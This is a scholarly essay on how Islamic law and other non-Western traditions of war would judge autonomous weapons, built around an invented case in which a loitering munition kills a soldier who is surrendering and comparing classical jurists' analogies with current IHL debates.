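# Non-Western laws of war and autonomous weapons

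## What an autonomous weapon decides, and which traditions are asked about it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have long had crude ones, such as land mines and the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Newer models fly, carry cameras and recognition software, and can search for people as well as missiles. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In November 2026 they agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

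Those talks use the language of international humanitarian law (IHL), the modern treaty and customary law on conduct in armed conflict. Other rules about killing in war are much older, and some still guide people who carry weapons. Ahmed Al-Dawoody advises the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, on Islamic law. He writes in the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium* that most present-day armed conflicts take place in Muslim contexts, and that many of the armed groups in them take Islamic law as their reference for the use of force. The Martens clause, the treaty rule that people stay protected by custom, humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies, may also give such traditions a role in IHL itself. What these traditions imply for a weapon that picks its own target is unclear, because their classical authors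 wrote long before anyone could build one.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or a radar echo, and its software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to strike. A match triggers the strike. Because a profile describes a class rather than an individual, the person who activates the weapon does not know whom or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out. The ICRC does not count weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a human has already chosen as autonomous weapons, nor software that recommends targets to a human.

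Diplomats have fought over how to word the definition of an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Some feared that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair's team responded by adding a clause under which a weapon still counts when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In a machine transcript of the closing session published by the United Nations, the chair explains that the definition depends on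 what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It seems to exclude a weapon sent against one particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves, but it includes a weapon that picks its own targets from a class it was sent against.

Lang (2023), in *Regulating Weapons*, reports Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's comparison of the British and American definitions of an autonomous weapon. The British definition covered only systems capable of "higher level intent and direction", which let the ministry class many weapons as not autonomous and so spare them scrutiny.

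### The judgements a machine may take over

"Decide" is a loose word for what such a weapon does. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch it, and that humans must still judge whether an attack is lawful. But the weapon matches sensor data to a profile where a soldier would otherwise have used judgement, and IHL has rules governing that judgement.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive.

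The principle of distinction requires someone to judge whether a person is a fighter. A uniform may settle this, but often it depends on the person's intention. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection from attack if he means to sell them. If he means to hand them to the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities, though the theft would look the same on camera.

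Whether the expected harm is acceptable depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to estimate that before knowing where it will strike. Whether the attack should continue is a separate question. A rifleman has a second or so between choosing and killing, but a weapon that circles for most of an hour leaves time for the facts to change, possibly with nobody watching.

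An autonomous weapon also has to judge whether a surrender is real. IHL forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds, sickness or surrender), but there is no agreed gesture for surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to talk. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to shoulder it. A person can also go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

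A machine may make some of these judgements better than others. A thermal camera may well detect an armed man at night more reliably than a tired sentry does, but be very bad at detecting that he has given up. A tradition could therefore allow a commander to hand over one judgement but not another, so it helps to keep them separate.

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, so when activating it the commander must make sure that every strike it could carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful. It concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, weapons aimed at people would be very hard to use lawfully, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a person may become protected. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes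 banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger.

### The test case

Lawyers in this field often reason from invented incidents. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) contains dozens, built around a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta. It deliberately supplies no legal conclusions, and asks users to base their reasoning on the stated facts and declare any assumptions they add. The same approach suits a comparison of traditions, because if the facts stay fixed, differences in the verdict must come from the rules or from the people interpreting them. The following case and its figures are also invented.

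At 14:00 a commander releases a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It searches a block of farmland four kilometres by three and can stay in the air for 40 minutes. About thirty enemy infantry are crossing the block towards the commander's position. The villagers left two days earlier. The munition's target profile is a person on foot with a long weapon. It can strike once, and if it finds no target, it lands in an empty field and disarms itself.

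The commander can recall the munition by radio until its final dive, which lasts about eight seconds. Enemy jamming leaves enough bandwidth for the recall signal and the munition's position, but not for pictures. The commander has read in the manual that the software holds fire when it detects raised, empty hands, and that the maker has not tested other gestures.

At 14:26 a soldier walks out of a line of trees to surrender, holding his rifle flat above his head in both hands. The munition matches him to the profile, dives and kills him. No human had identified him. The blast hurts nobody else, and the commander learns what happened from a patrol an hour later.

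Some of these details are deliberate. The case includes no civilians, so attention falls on the fighter and his surrender. The commander could have successfully recalled the munition, but nothing prompted a recall. The commander wanted to stop an advance and did not want a surrendering man dead, yet knew in general terms that the munition might fail to recognize a surrender. The case doesn't specify the religion of the two people or whether the war is just, because the traditions differ on whether these matter. If a verdict seems to depend on one fact, a reader can test this by changing only that fact, for example by supposing that the munition could not be recalled.

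IHL protected the dead man from attack, but it is less clear that the commander broke the law. The GGE on LAWS listed measures that states should take to keep control, including limits on duration, area and number of engagements, and a means of deactivation. The commander's plan has all of these. The same list would restrict the weapons to "military objects", which leaves it unclear whether they may target enemy soldiers, and the ICRC complained that the draft of July 2026 contained no ban on targeting people. A defence lawyer would say that the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably know at the time, and that a human marksman might also have fired at a man with a rifle. That defence is weaker here because the commander knew that the maker had tested only one way of surrendering, and soldiers who surrender while still holding a weapon are not rare enough to ignore.

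### Who answers for the death, and whether it was an indignity

Two objections to autonomous weapons recur in the literature, and the test case raises both. The first is that nobody is accountable for the death, because none of the people who contributed to it did the thing that was wrong. The commander did not choose this man as the target. The programmers wrote a profile, perhaps years earlier, for a war they knew nothing about. The maker disclosed the limits of its tests, and punishing the munition would be absurd.

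The standard legal reply is that responsibility cannot pass to machines, a principle that the GGE on LAWS included in its draft. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the chair of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, described some states as wanting new rules to bridge "supposed" accountability gaps, since IHL places its duties on states and individuals. Under this principle some human must answer, but it doesn't settle which one, and blame usually requires knowledge or intent. In the test case the gap is fairly narrow, because the manual gave the commander notice. It would be much wider if neither the maker nor the commander had any reason to expect the software failure. Lang reports that Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to serve as "accountability attractors", meaning that armed forces should arrange beforehand for someone who can be held to account.

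The dignity objection would apply even if accountability were perfect. Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse suggest that death by machine decision would turn war into slaughter, with the enemy soldier like an animal on an automated conveyor belt. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, gives the example of a derelict university building full of disease-carrying vermin. Most people would happily send in a robot to exterminate the vermin, but sending the same robot against human beings seems to express contempt for them, however accurate it is. In Lang's account, Robert Sparrow argues that people share an understanding that desecrating a corpse is wrong, and could come to share a similar one about weapons whose use shows no respect for the people targeted.

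Kahn does not think this justifies a total ban. He imagines an officer who must capture a position in a just war. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while some highly advanced machines would reliably tell civilians from fighters. Using the machines seems permissible, and it seems obligatory if taking the position would also prevent mass atrocities. Kahn thinks this holds even if the officer could send a well-disciplined company of soldiers instead, provided that the machines are still better at telling civilians from fighters. His test is whether the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would.

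That is a good argument against an absolute prohibition, but it depends on an ability that the munition in the test case lacked. A responsible combatant who saw the rifle go up would have held fire. Ronald Arkin, a leading defender of such weapons, argued in 2010 that a robot can be more cautious than a frightened soldier because it does not need to protect itself. He has a point, since this munition would have risked nothing by circling once more, but nobody had built it to do so.

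### The traditions

Islamic rules of war rest on the Qur'an, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, and the work of jurists who drew on both to develop the *siyar*, the branch of Islamic law on war and relations with other peoples. This law is mostly uncodified. Its interpreters today include state fatwa institutions, professors and, as Al-Dawoody stresses, armed groups themselves.

The Hindu sources are more varied. The Mahabharata and the Ramayana are epics in which warriors argue over whether a blow was fair. The Laws of Manu is a treatise on duty that includes rules for combat, and the Arthashastra is a manual for kings. Brahmin commentators interpreted these works for centuries, and many kinds of teachers and scholars do so now.

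Buddhism has little that resembles a law of war for soldiers. Its sources include the Buddha's discourses, later commentaries, and the Vinaya, a monastic code with detailed case law on killing. The Vinaya binds monks and nuns, and monastic communities interpret and apply it. For laypeople, including soldiers, the teaching on killing is ethical guidance rather than law.

Chinese thought on war comes from Confucian, Mohist and Daoist writings and from military manuals such as Sunzi's *Art of War*. *The Tianxia System and the Search for a Common Ground* (Frettingham and Hwang, 2018) surveys the three schools and finds that they disagree. Confucians let a true king punish a tyrant, while Daoists distrust the idea of a righteous war and accept only self-defence. Scholars interpret these texts as ethics and advice to rulers more than as law.

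Jewish law is based on the Hebrew Bible (especially Deuteronomy), the Talmud, and medieval codes such as that of Maimonides, and rabbis settle new cases by reasoning from old ones. For most of two thousand years there was no Jewish army, so rulings on actual soldiers are scarce before the twentieth century.

Many separate African peoples have their own rules of war. They passed most of these rules down orally as custom, and elders and councils applied them. Indigenous rules in Australia and the Americas vary just as much. Law, ceremony and story are often hard to separate there, particular elders in each nation hold the authority to interpret them, and much of the written record comes from colonial outsiders.

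"Non-Western" is a poor name for this collection. The historian James Turner Johnson, whom Frettingham and Hwang quote, puts the Hebraic world among the deep roots of the Western just war tradition, so Jewish law is in part an ancestor of that tradition. Religion doesn't separate Western from non-Western traditions either. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, though Lang notes that armies kept using it until gunpowder replaced it. Western influence has also shaped how other traditions are read. William Jones, a British judge in Calcutta, published an English *Laws of Manu* in 1794 for use in colonial courts, which did much to make Europeans see it as *the* Hindu law book. Al-Dawoody likewise reads the classical Muslim jurists through the categories of IHL when he finds distinction, proportionality and precaution echoed in their work.

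Such parallels are useful but can mislead, because, as Frettingham and Hwang warn, a principle abstract enough to appear in several traditions may conceal different practices. In the old Chinese imperial order, for example, what counted as a just cause depended partly on how close the people concerned stood to the centre of a hierarchy, so two parties could accept the principle and still fight different wars. People within the same tradition also disagree. Classical Muslim jurists gave conflicting rulings on siege engines, poison, fire-tipped arrows and night attacks, and Sunni Islam has no single authority to choose between them. Hindus, Buddhists and Jews have no such authority either, and no council speaks for all African or all Indigenous peoples. A "Hindu" or "Buddhist" verdict on the dead soldier is therefore always somebody's reading of a particular text, and another competent reader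 may reach a different verdict.

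## How Islamic law judges a weapon its texts never mention

Muslim jurists of the first centuries worked largely from cases. Someone would ask whether an army could flood a town with children in it, the jurist would answer, and his students would vary the facts to find out where the answer stopped holding. Fadel, in *International law in general in the medieval Islamic world*, thinks the questions reflect what soldiers and officials faced on the Byzantine frontier. The leading early author on siyar was Muhammad al-Shaybani (d. 805), who headed the Abbasid judiciary for a time. His teaching became part of the core of the Hanafi school of law. His *Longer Book* survives only inside a commentary by al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Central Asian jurist, and there is some doubt about whether al-Shaybani wrote it.

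Neither man had encountered a weapon that picks its own target. But they knew of weapons whose users could not control who was hit, and they had a procedure for applying an old ruling to a new case.

### From text to ruling

A Sunni jurist looks first in the Qur'an, then in the *sunna* (what the Prophet said, did and tacitly approved), then for a consensus of earlier jurists. If none of these settles the matter, he reasons by analogy, or *qiyas*. *Islamic law and international humanitarian law* (Al-Dawoody, 2017) lists these four as the "agreed-upon" sources, though Fadel points out that analogy is a way of drawing inferences from the other three.

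An analogy needs a case with a settled ruling, a cause that explains the ruling, and a new case that shares the cause. Qomariyah (1994), in *Al-Ghazālī's Theory of Munasaba*, gives an old example. When someone asked the Prophet whether kissing breaks a fast, he asked what they thought about gargling. Gargling leaves the fast intact because it can lead to drinking but is not drinking, and the same reasoning applies to kissing, which can lead to sex but is not sex. The hard part is identifying the cause, because the texts often don't state it.

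Jurists disagree about which methods they may use beyond analogy. Some appeal to custom, others to "blocking the means", which forbids a harmless thing because it leads to a harmful one. The most important of these methods for war is public interest, *maslaha*. The Hanbali jurist al-Tufi (d. 1316) was even willing to put public interest ahead of a text. The Shafi'i jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) was far more careful. As Ebrahim Moosa explains in his chapter of Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky's *Islamic Legal Thought* (2013), al-Ghazali held that revelation aims to preserve religion, life, reason, offspring and property, and that the public interest consists in protecting these five. He thought that anyone who treats public interest as a further source alongside the recognized ones is making up law.

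Twelver Shia jurists, who belong to the largest Shia branch, by contrast count the teaching of the twelve Imams as part of the sunna. They reject most analogy because people cannot be sure why God made a rule unless God has said so. Their fourth source is reason, *'aql*. A jurist may conclude by reason alone that injustice is wrong, or that a duty to achieve something includes a duty to take the necessary steps. If neither text nor reason gives an answer, the jurist applies default rules, which usually require caution when a life is at stake.

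### Whom the jurists protect

The basic text on who may be killed is Qur'an 2:190, which tells believers to fight "those who fight against you" and not to transgress. Reports from the Prophet name five protected groups: women, children, the elderly, the clergy, and the *'usafa'*, hired hands who looked after animals and baggage but did not fight. Al-Dawoody writes that later jurists grasped the logic of this list and added the sick, the blind, the insane, farmers, traders and craftsmen. He would add medics and military reporters as the modern counterparts of the hired hands.

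All of these people can lose their protection by taking part in the fighting, and the jurists argued at length about what counts as taking part. They considered a woman who throws stones at soldiers, one who patrols the enemy's forces, one who helps only by funding the army with her own money, and an old man whom the enemy brings to the battlefield to plan operations.

These cases reflect a dispute about why Muslims may kill enemies in war. *The Rules of Killing at War* (Abou El Fadl, 1999) quotes the Andalusian jurist Ibn Rushd (d. 1198), who saw that the reason determines who is exempt. If the reason is unbelief, no enemy is exempt in principle, and some jurists who took this view spared women and children only because they could be useful to Muslims. If the reason is the capacity to fight, peasants and serfs are exempt as well. Al-Sarakhsi held the second view, arguing that unbelief is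 a grave crime but lies between a person and God, and that Muslims kill enemies to avert the danger they pose. Abou El Fadl finds that this view prevailed after the tenth century. *The Inviolability of the Non-Muslims in Islamic Law* (Sharawi, 2020) shows that the classical Sunni schools nevertheless remained divided over whether every human being is inviolable to begin with.

The commentator al-Razi (d. 1209) read the verse even more narrowly. He held that someone willing and prepared to fight is a combatant only metaphorically until he enters combat. Taken literally, his definition would rule out attacks on enemy soldiers who are asleep or eating lunch, which IHL permits. A target profile of "a person on foot with a long weapon" would then be too broad even before anybody surrendered.

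Islamic law provides for surrender through *aman*, a grant of safety. Al-Dawoody writes that if an enemy fighter asks for it in speech or writing, or shows by a gesture that he is laying down his arms, the Muslim side must grant it. The fighter then has the rights of a civilian resident and is not a prisoner of war. Prisoners could be treated much worse. Most classical jurists allowed the ruler to execute, enslave, ransom or free captured men as the interest of the Muslims required, while others insisted on release or exchange. But even the harsher majority left that decision to the ruler, and so not to the individual fighter.

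An enemy fighter can also become protected by converting to Islam, a ground for protection that IHL lacks. Fadel notes that the Prophet recognized battlefield conversions even when they looked like attempts to escape death. In the best-known report, a young commander, Usama ibn Zayd, kills a man who professed Islam as Usama was about to strike him. Usama explains that the man spoke out of fear, and the Prophet asks whether he had cut open the man's heart to find out. The man's spoken words had made him immune from attack, and a camera would not have detected them.

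### Weapons that cannot pick their victims

The mangonel was a siege engine that threw large stones, often over a wall and often at night, so its crew did not know whom they would hit. Jurists who permitted it cited a report that the Prophet set one up at the siege of Ta'if in 630. They also cited his answer, when asked about women and children killed in night raids, that they belonged with the enemy. The Prophet had also explicitly forbidden killing women and children, so the jurists reconciled the two rulings by looking at what the attacker aims at. An army may aim at a fort with children inside, as long as it does not aim at the children.

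On that basis, most jurists allowed the mangonel against fortifications. Al-Shaybani went further than most and approved of stoning, burning or flooding an enemy city even if women, children and Muslim captives were inside. He reasoned that every city contains such people, so an army that had to spare them all could never go to war.

The rule was stricter in wars against Muslim rebels who had a plausible religious case for their revolt. Abou El Fadl records that armies could not use mangonels, flame throwers or flooding against them unless absolutely necessary, and could not kill the wounded or those running away. Many Hanafis did allow killing the wounded and those running away if the rebels had reinforcements. The weapons were just as indiscriminate in either kind of war, so the stricter rule reflected the jurists' greater concern for the people they might hit.

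Night attacks raised the same difficulty. Al-Dawoody explains that the jurists worried about them because people fighting in the dark cannot see one another, so the combat is no longer between individuals. Some jurists prohibited night attacks, and some classed them as "disliked", a legal category for acts that a believer does better to avoid. Others permitted them only when military necessity absolutely required it, but disagreed about what counted as military necessity.

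Jurists also disagreed about poison. Al-Shaybani permitted poison-tipped arrows, as the legal researcher Alannah Travers notes, and al-Sarakhsi defended such harsh methods, arguing that Muslims had a duty to break the enemy's strength. Maliki jurists objected, partly because the enemy could shoot the arrows back. Twelver Shia jurists had a more direct text, a report through the Imams that the Prophet forbade casting poison into the enemy's land. Some of them read it as a ban, while others thought it discouraged the use of poison without banning it.

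Fire is the most instructive of these weapons because the objection in the text is to burning itself. In a report collected by al-Bayhaqi (d. 1066) and reproduced in Hadith Unlocked's *Expeditions*, the Prophet orders a man to burn a particular enemy, then calls him back and tells him to kill the enemy without burning him, "for only the Lord of the Fire punishes with fire". The Prophet's cousin Ibn Abbas later cited the same principle against the caliph Ali, who had burned some people to death. Ibn Abbas said he would have killed them too, but without using fire.

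According to another report in Hadith Unlocked, however, the Prophet cut down and burned the palm trees of the Banu al-Nadir, a Jewish tribe of Medina. Yet his successor Abu Bakr told an army commander not to burn palms. Al-Bayhaqi reconciled the texts by treating the burning of captured enemies as a separate matter from the burning of those still resisting. In HadithWeb's *Book of Journeys*, an online translation of his chapters on war, the report from Ibn Abbas appears under a heading about burning polytheists after capture. Not everyone accepted this distinction. Al-Dawoody finds that one group prohibited shooting fire-tipped arrows at a fort, one disliked it, and one allowed it out of military necessity or in retaliation for the same act.

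### The enemy behind a shield

*Tatarrus* is the use of protected people as a shield. The jurists distinguished between shields of people from the enemy's side, such as women and children, and shields of Muslim prisoners. Al-Shaybani let archers shoot in both cases as long as they aimed at the enemy fighters. So the test was again what the attacker aimed at, though here the archer could see whom he was likely to hit.

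Al-Ghazali considered the hardest version, in which an enemy army advances behind a line of Muslim prisoners. No text permits Muslims to kill an innocent Muslim, and some forbid it. But if the defenders hold their fire, the enemy will overrun the country and kill everyone, including the prisoners. Al-Ghazali concluded that the defenders may shoot. According to Qomariyah, he reasoned that the law plainly aims to reduce killing, and that shooting would leave fewer people dead.

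He set three conditions on the permission in *al-Mustasfa*, his last great work on legal theory. The interest at stake must be a necessity, on the level of life itself. The danger must be certain or nearly so, and it must threaten the whole community. Under these conditions, Muslims may not shoot at an enemy sheltering behind prisoners in a fortress they could simply leave alone. Nor may the passengers of a sinking boat throw one person overboard to save the rest, because a boatload of people is not the whole community.

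These conditions fit a more general maxim cited in the Yaqeen Institute's *War, Islam, and the Sanctity of Life* (2017), that one removes a greater harm by a lesser one and never the reverse. They are also easy to ignore. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Abu Yahya al-Libi's Human Shields in Modern Jihad*, al-Qaida's Abu Yahya al-Libi wrote a 36-page monograph on tatarrus, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the movement's leaders, later referred to it. A bomber who calls the bystanders on a busy street shields still cannot show that the whole community would have perished without the attack.

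### From siege engines to weapons of mass destruction

The classical jurists wrote nothing about nuclear weapons, so their successors had to use the procedure. They came to incompatible results.

In 2003 the Saudi cleric Nasr al-Fahd issued a fatwa (a legal opinion) permitting weapons of mass destruction against the United States. He argued largely by analogy with the mangonel. Early Muslims had besieged cities with weapons that killed people they could not see, and he argued that necessity justified weapons of mass destruction just as it had justified those. Middle East Forum's *Can Strategy Make a Weapon Halal?*, an opinion piece by Mohammad Taha Ali, reports that mainstream scholars rejected the fatwa for ignoring core legal principles and treaty obligations. The analogy is also flawed. The mangonel was permissible because the army was trying to reach fighters behind a wall and the other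 deaths were incidental, whereas the target of a bomb that destroys a city is the city itself.

The opposite camp holds that Islamic law forbids the weapons altogether. Travers cites Sohail Hashmi, a scholar of Islamic ethics, who argues that the classical limits rule out any weapon with indiscriminate effects, including nuclear arms. Khamenei, as Iran's Supreme Leader, called such weapons immoral for much the same reason. Ali thinks this position also helped Iran in nuclear negotiations. It probably did, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

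Yusuf al-Qaradawi (1926–2022), an Egyptian scholar in Qatar whose television programme reached a very large audience, held that Muslims may build these weapons but not use them. He based the permission to build on Qur'an 8:60, which tells believers to prepare what force they can in order to frighten their enemies, and the prohibition on use on the ban on killing people who do not fight. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since a weapon does not frighten an enemy who is sure that its owner will never fire it. A jurist who takes "blocking the means" seriously would want to forbid building the weapons too. Al-Qaradawi's distinction is still useful for autonomous weapons, because a state could be allowed to possess a munition for destroying radars or tanks but forbidden to load it with a profile of a human being.

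Ali argues from this history that classical law "regulates conduct, not tools." In his account, the jurists considered a method's effects on noncombatants and the limits of necessity, and never declared a weapon *halal* (permitted) or *haram* (forbidden) as such. He is right about the mangonel. The jurists accepted its use against a foreign fort but almost never against Muslim rebels, which would make no sense if they were judging the engine itself.

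The rules on fire fit his claim less well. The Prophet objected to burning as a way of killing, not to its effect on bystanders, since the man he spared from burning was still to be killed. The jurists who banned fire-tipped arrows outright were banning a tool. Al-Bayhaqi read the ban as covering captives, which makes it partly a rule about conduct, but that reading requires an argument that some jurists did not accept.

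The distinction also requires a jurist to separate the tool from the conduct. An archer chose whom to shoot, but an autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice. A jurist who examines the conduct without the tool therefore leaves out some of the conduct.

### Two analogies for the loitering munition

In the test case, the soldier who held his rifle above his head at 14:26 was asking for aman, so he had a right to quarter under Islamic law. It is harder to determine whether the commander was allowed to release the munition at all, and no text covers that question.

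A jurist might start from the settled ruling that an army may use a mangonel to throw stones into a fort. He would take the cause of that ruling to be that the army needs to hit fighters it cannot reach one by one, and aims at nobody else. The same cause applies to the munition, because the commander released it only to stop the infantry. Like the child behind the fort's wall, the surrendering soldier was a protected person whom nobody aimed at and whom the weapon could not spare. The jurist would conclude that the release was lawful and the death was a misfortune. The munition even compares well with the mangonel because, unlike a stone, it can be called back after release.

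Now suppose that the jurist starts from fire and reads the reports as al-Bayhaqi did, so that an army may burn an enemy who resists but not one who is in its hands. He takes the cause to be that a man who has stopped resisting is owed a restraint that a fighter is not, so a lawful means can become forbidden from one minute to the next. The munition was lawful at 14:25 and forbidden a minute later, but it carried on as before because its software did not register the change and nobody was watching. A commander who releases such a weapon over infantry knows that any of them may surrender and that the weapon may fail to detect it, so the release was unlawful.

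The facts are the same in both analogies, but the verdict reversed because the jurist chose a different settled case and read a different cause into it. Al-Ghazali's ranking of analogies doesn't show which one is stronger. He had most confidence in an analogy when a text itself indicates the cause. The mangonel reports indicate none, and the one reason given in the fire report, that fire belongs to God, applies to little besides fire.

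Still, the mangonel analogy is the weaker of the two. The jurists debated the mangonel for situations where individual combat was impossible, typically against an enemy behind walls. The infantry in the test case were walking across open fields, where a soldier with binoculars could have picked them out and seen the rifle go up. The mangonel also could not be made to discriminate, whereas the munition's maker could have tested more than one gesture of surrender. And because the munition matched this particular man to its profile and dived at him, rather than hitting whoever was there as a stone would, it is strange to call his death incidental. The fire analogy is also imperfect, because a soldier walking out of a line of trees, still holding a rifle, is not yet a captive. A strict reader of al-Bayhaqi could therefore say that the ban did not yet apply. But the law of aman already treats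 the gesture of surrender as decisive, which answers most of that objection.

If the mangonel analogy fails, the commander cannot justify the killing by public interest. Al-Ghazali allowed the knowing killing of a protected person only when the whole community was threatened with destruction. Thirty infantry crossing a farm might take a position, or perhaps win a battle, but they do not pose that threat. The commander would have to argue that he did not kill the man knowingly. He had read the manual, so he knew about the risk but not about the man, and the classical rule about aiming is unclear on which kind of knowledge matters.

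Two changes to the facts would make the commander's position worse. If the enemy were Muslim rebels with a plausible cause, even the mangonel would be allowed only in absolute necessity, which a commander with a rifle company available could hardly claim. If a sandstorm or nightfall had hidden the battlefield, the closer precedent would be the night attack, on which the jurists held three different views.

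A Twelver jurist would probably reject both analogies, because no text states the cause that either one depends on. The jurist would be left with the general duty to respect a request for quarter and the need for caution where a life is at stake. Both are reasons against releasing a weapon that its user knows may kill a man who is asking for quarter, though a jurist who thinks the general permission to fight already covers the case could disagree. Muhammad and Rahmani, in *Autonomous Weapons without Responsibility*, instead base their argument against autonomous weapons under Islamic law on the question of who is responsible for the death.

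## Islamic law on who may fight and who pays for a death

Muhammad and Rahmani are among the few scholars who have written about autonomous weapons from within Islamic law. These scholars work in Pakistan, Iran, Egypt and Indonesia, and the studies discussed here date from 2023 onwards. No state fatwa office or international council of jurists seems to have issued a fatwa or resolution on these weapons. *Manufacturing of fully autonomous weapons and their use in the war* (Majid, 2025) is the closest to an official ruling, and it forbids both making and using them. Majid is a research officer at Pakistan's Council of Islamic Ideology, which advises parliament on whether laws conform to Islam, but he writes in his own name.

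The quality of this literature varies. In *A Jurisprudential Inquiry into the Killer Humanoid Robot (book)*, Sadeghi reviews a 101-page Persian book and finds that much of it copies news reports and legal textbooks without connecting them to killer robots.

### Why most of these writers forbid the weapons

The usual starting point is *ahliyya*, or legal capacity, which is the standing to hold duties and answer for one's acts. A sane adult has full capacity, while a child or an insane person has only partial capacity. Muhammad and Rahmani argue that sin, reward, retaliation and compensation all presuppose an actor with reason and will. An autonomous weapon has neither, so when it kills, the law cannot attribute the death to anyone. They also hold that Islamic law allows military action only by an actor who is known and accountable.

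They also argue that a machine cannot perform *jihad*. Fighting in a just war is jihad, an act of devotion that only a sane, adult Muslim can perform and that requires *niyya*, the intention that gives an act its religious character. They point out that Muslim states have joined the Geneva Conventions and that Islamic law obliges Muslims to keep their agreements, so a weapon that breaks IHL also breaks Islamic law. They conclude that nobody may use an autonomous weapon to attack, but that using one to protect civilians, soldiers or installations may be lawful.

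Saputra and Daipon (2026), in *Autonomous Warfare and Moral Dilemmas*, start from similar premises but reach a milder conclusion. They argue that holding a machine responsible is a category error, like blaming a rock or the wind. Responsibility falls on the engineers, the military planners and the politicians who approved the weapon, according to what each knew and how close each was to the outcome. If nobody in an army accepts responsibility for a death, the whole institution may share the sin. AI may assist in defence under tight human control, but it cannot take part in jihad. They offer this as a framework for jurists and state that it is not a fatwa.

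Majid focuses on the intention to kill one person and not another. In his reading, the jurists who let an army bombard a fort with protected people inside required that victory be impossible otherwise and that the attackers intend to hit only the fighters. He argues that only a human being can form an intention that distinguishes between people in this way, so a robot, which has no intentions, can never meet the second condition.

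These writers disagree more about making the weapons than about using them. Most commentators think Qur'an 8:60, the verse on preparing force against the enemy, covers the best weapons of every age. Muhammad and Rahmani report that some scholars would therefore regard building autonomous weapons as a collective duty once other countries have them. Other commentators read the Arabic word *min* in the verse as "some of", so that a state does its duty by keeping enough modern arms to deter an attack.

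Majid accepts the majority reading but finds an exception in it. The Prophet explained the verse's word for "strength" as shooting, which most naturally means archery, though the mangonel was more powerful and he used one himself. Majid reasons that the verse does not mainly refer to the mangonel because armies may use it only in special situations. On this reasoning, the verse would not cover a weapon that no army may ever use, and nobody may build one. His ban on building therefore depends entirely on his ban on use.

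Two Iranian legal scholars, Khalife and Esma'iltabar (2023), reach much the same conclusion in *The Proliferation of Autonomous Offensive Weapons in Islamic International Humanitarian Law* by examining the four sources of Twelver Shia law. From the Qur'an they cite the ban on transgression and a verse (2:205) against those who spread corruption and destroy crops and offspring, which they hold limit the command to gather strength. They also cite the Prophet's reported saying against casting poison into enemy land and extend it to autonomous weapons. On reason, the third source, they argue that all rational people find it unjust to use a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and that God also forbids what reason finds unjust. They could not rely on consensus, the fourth source, because they found no explicit ruling by any jurist.

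Most of this argument depends on the premise that the weapons cannot distinguish combatants from civilians. A munition with one small warhead, used over empty farmland, is not much like poison in a water supply. Reasoning from poison to software is also bold for Twelver scholars, given their tradition's distrust of analogy.

### An arrow has no capacity either

An arrow has no reason, will or religion, but jurists did not forbid archers to shoot, because the archer's capacity was enough. The argument from capacity therefore applies to a machine only if the machine counts as a fighter rather than a weapon, and these writers do not settle which it is. Saputra and Daipon insist that AI remains a tool however sophisticated it becomes, yet they exclude it from jihad because it lacks capacity, which no tool has.

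The exception for defence weakens the argument further. If every killing needs an actor with capacity at the moment of choice, a gun that guards a base by itself fails the test, as does a munition that searches for infantry. Defending Muslim territory is also jihad. Muhammad and Rahmani may be thinking of systems that shoot down missiles, but those are acceptable because they don't fire at people, not because they have any more capacity.

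A missing intention does not obviously make a killing unlawful either. Saputra and Daipon mention the soldier who fights in a just cause out of personal vengeance. He forfeits the reward of martyrdom, but it doesn't follow that he killed his enemy illegally. Muhammad and Rahmani, discussing arms manufacture, quote a saying of the Prophet that suggests the same, because it assigns merit to the people involved without requiring piety of the weapon. It says that God will admit three people to Paradise for a single arrow: the one who makes it, the one who supplies it and the one who shoots it.

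The best reply is that someone with capacity had to exercise judgement about the man who died, even if the machine itself did not need capacity. An archer looks at someone and decides to shoot, and the arrow carries out the decision. Islamic law gives the archer duties when making that decision, such as sparing anyone who asks for quarter, and only someone with capacity can perform them. Nobody was performing them when the munition in the test case matched the soldier to its profile at 14:26. On this view, the law would have allowed the strike if a person had been watching the pictures and had confirmed it.

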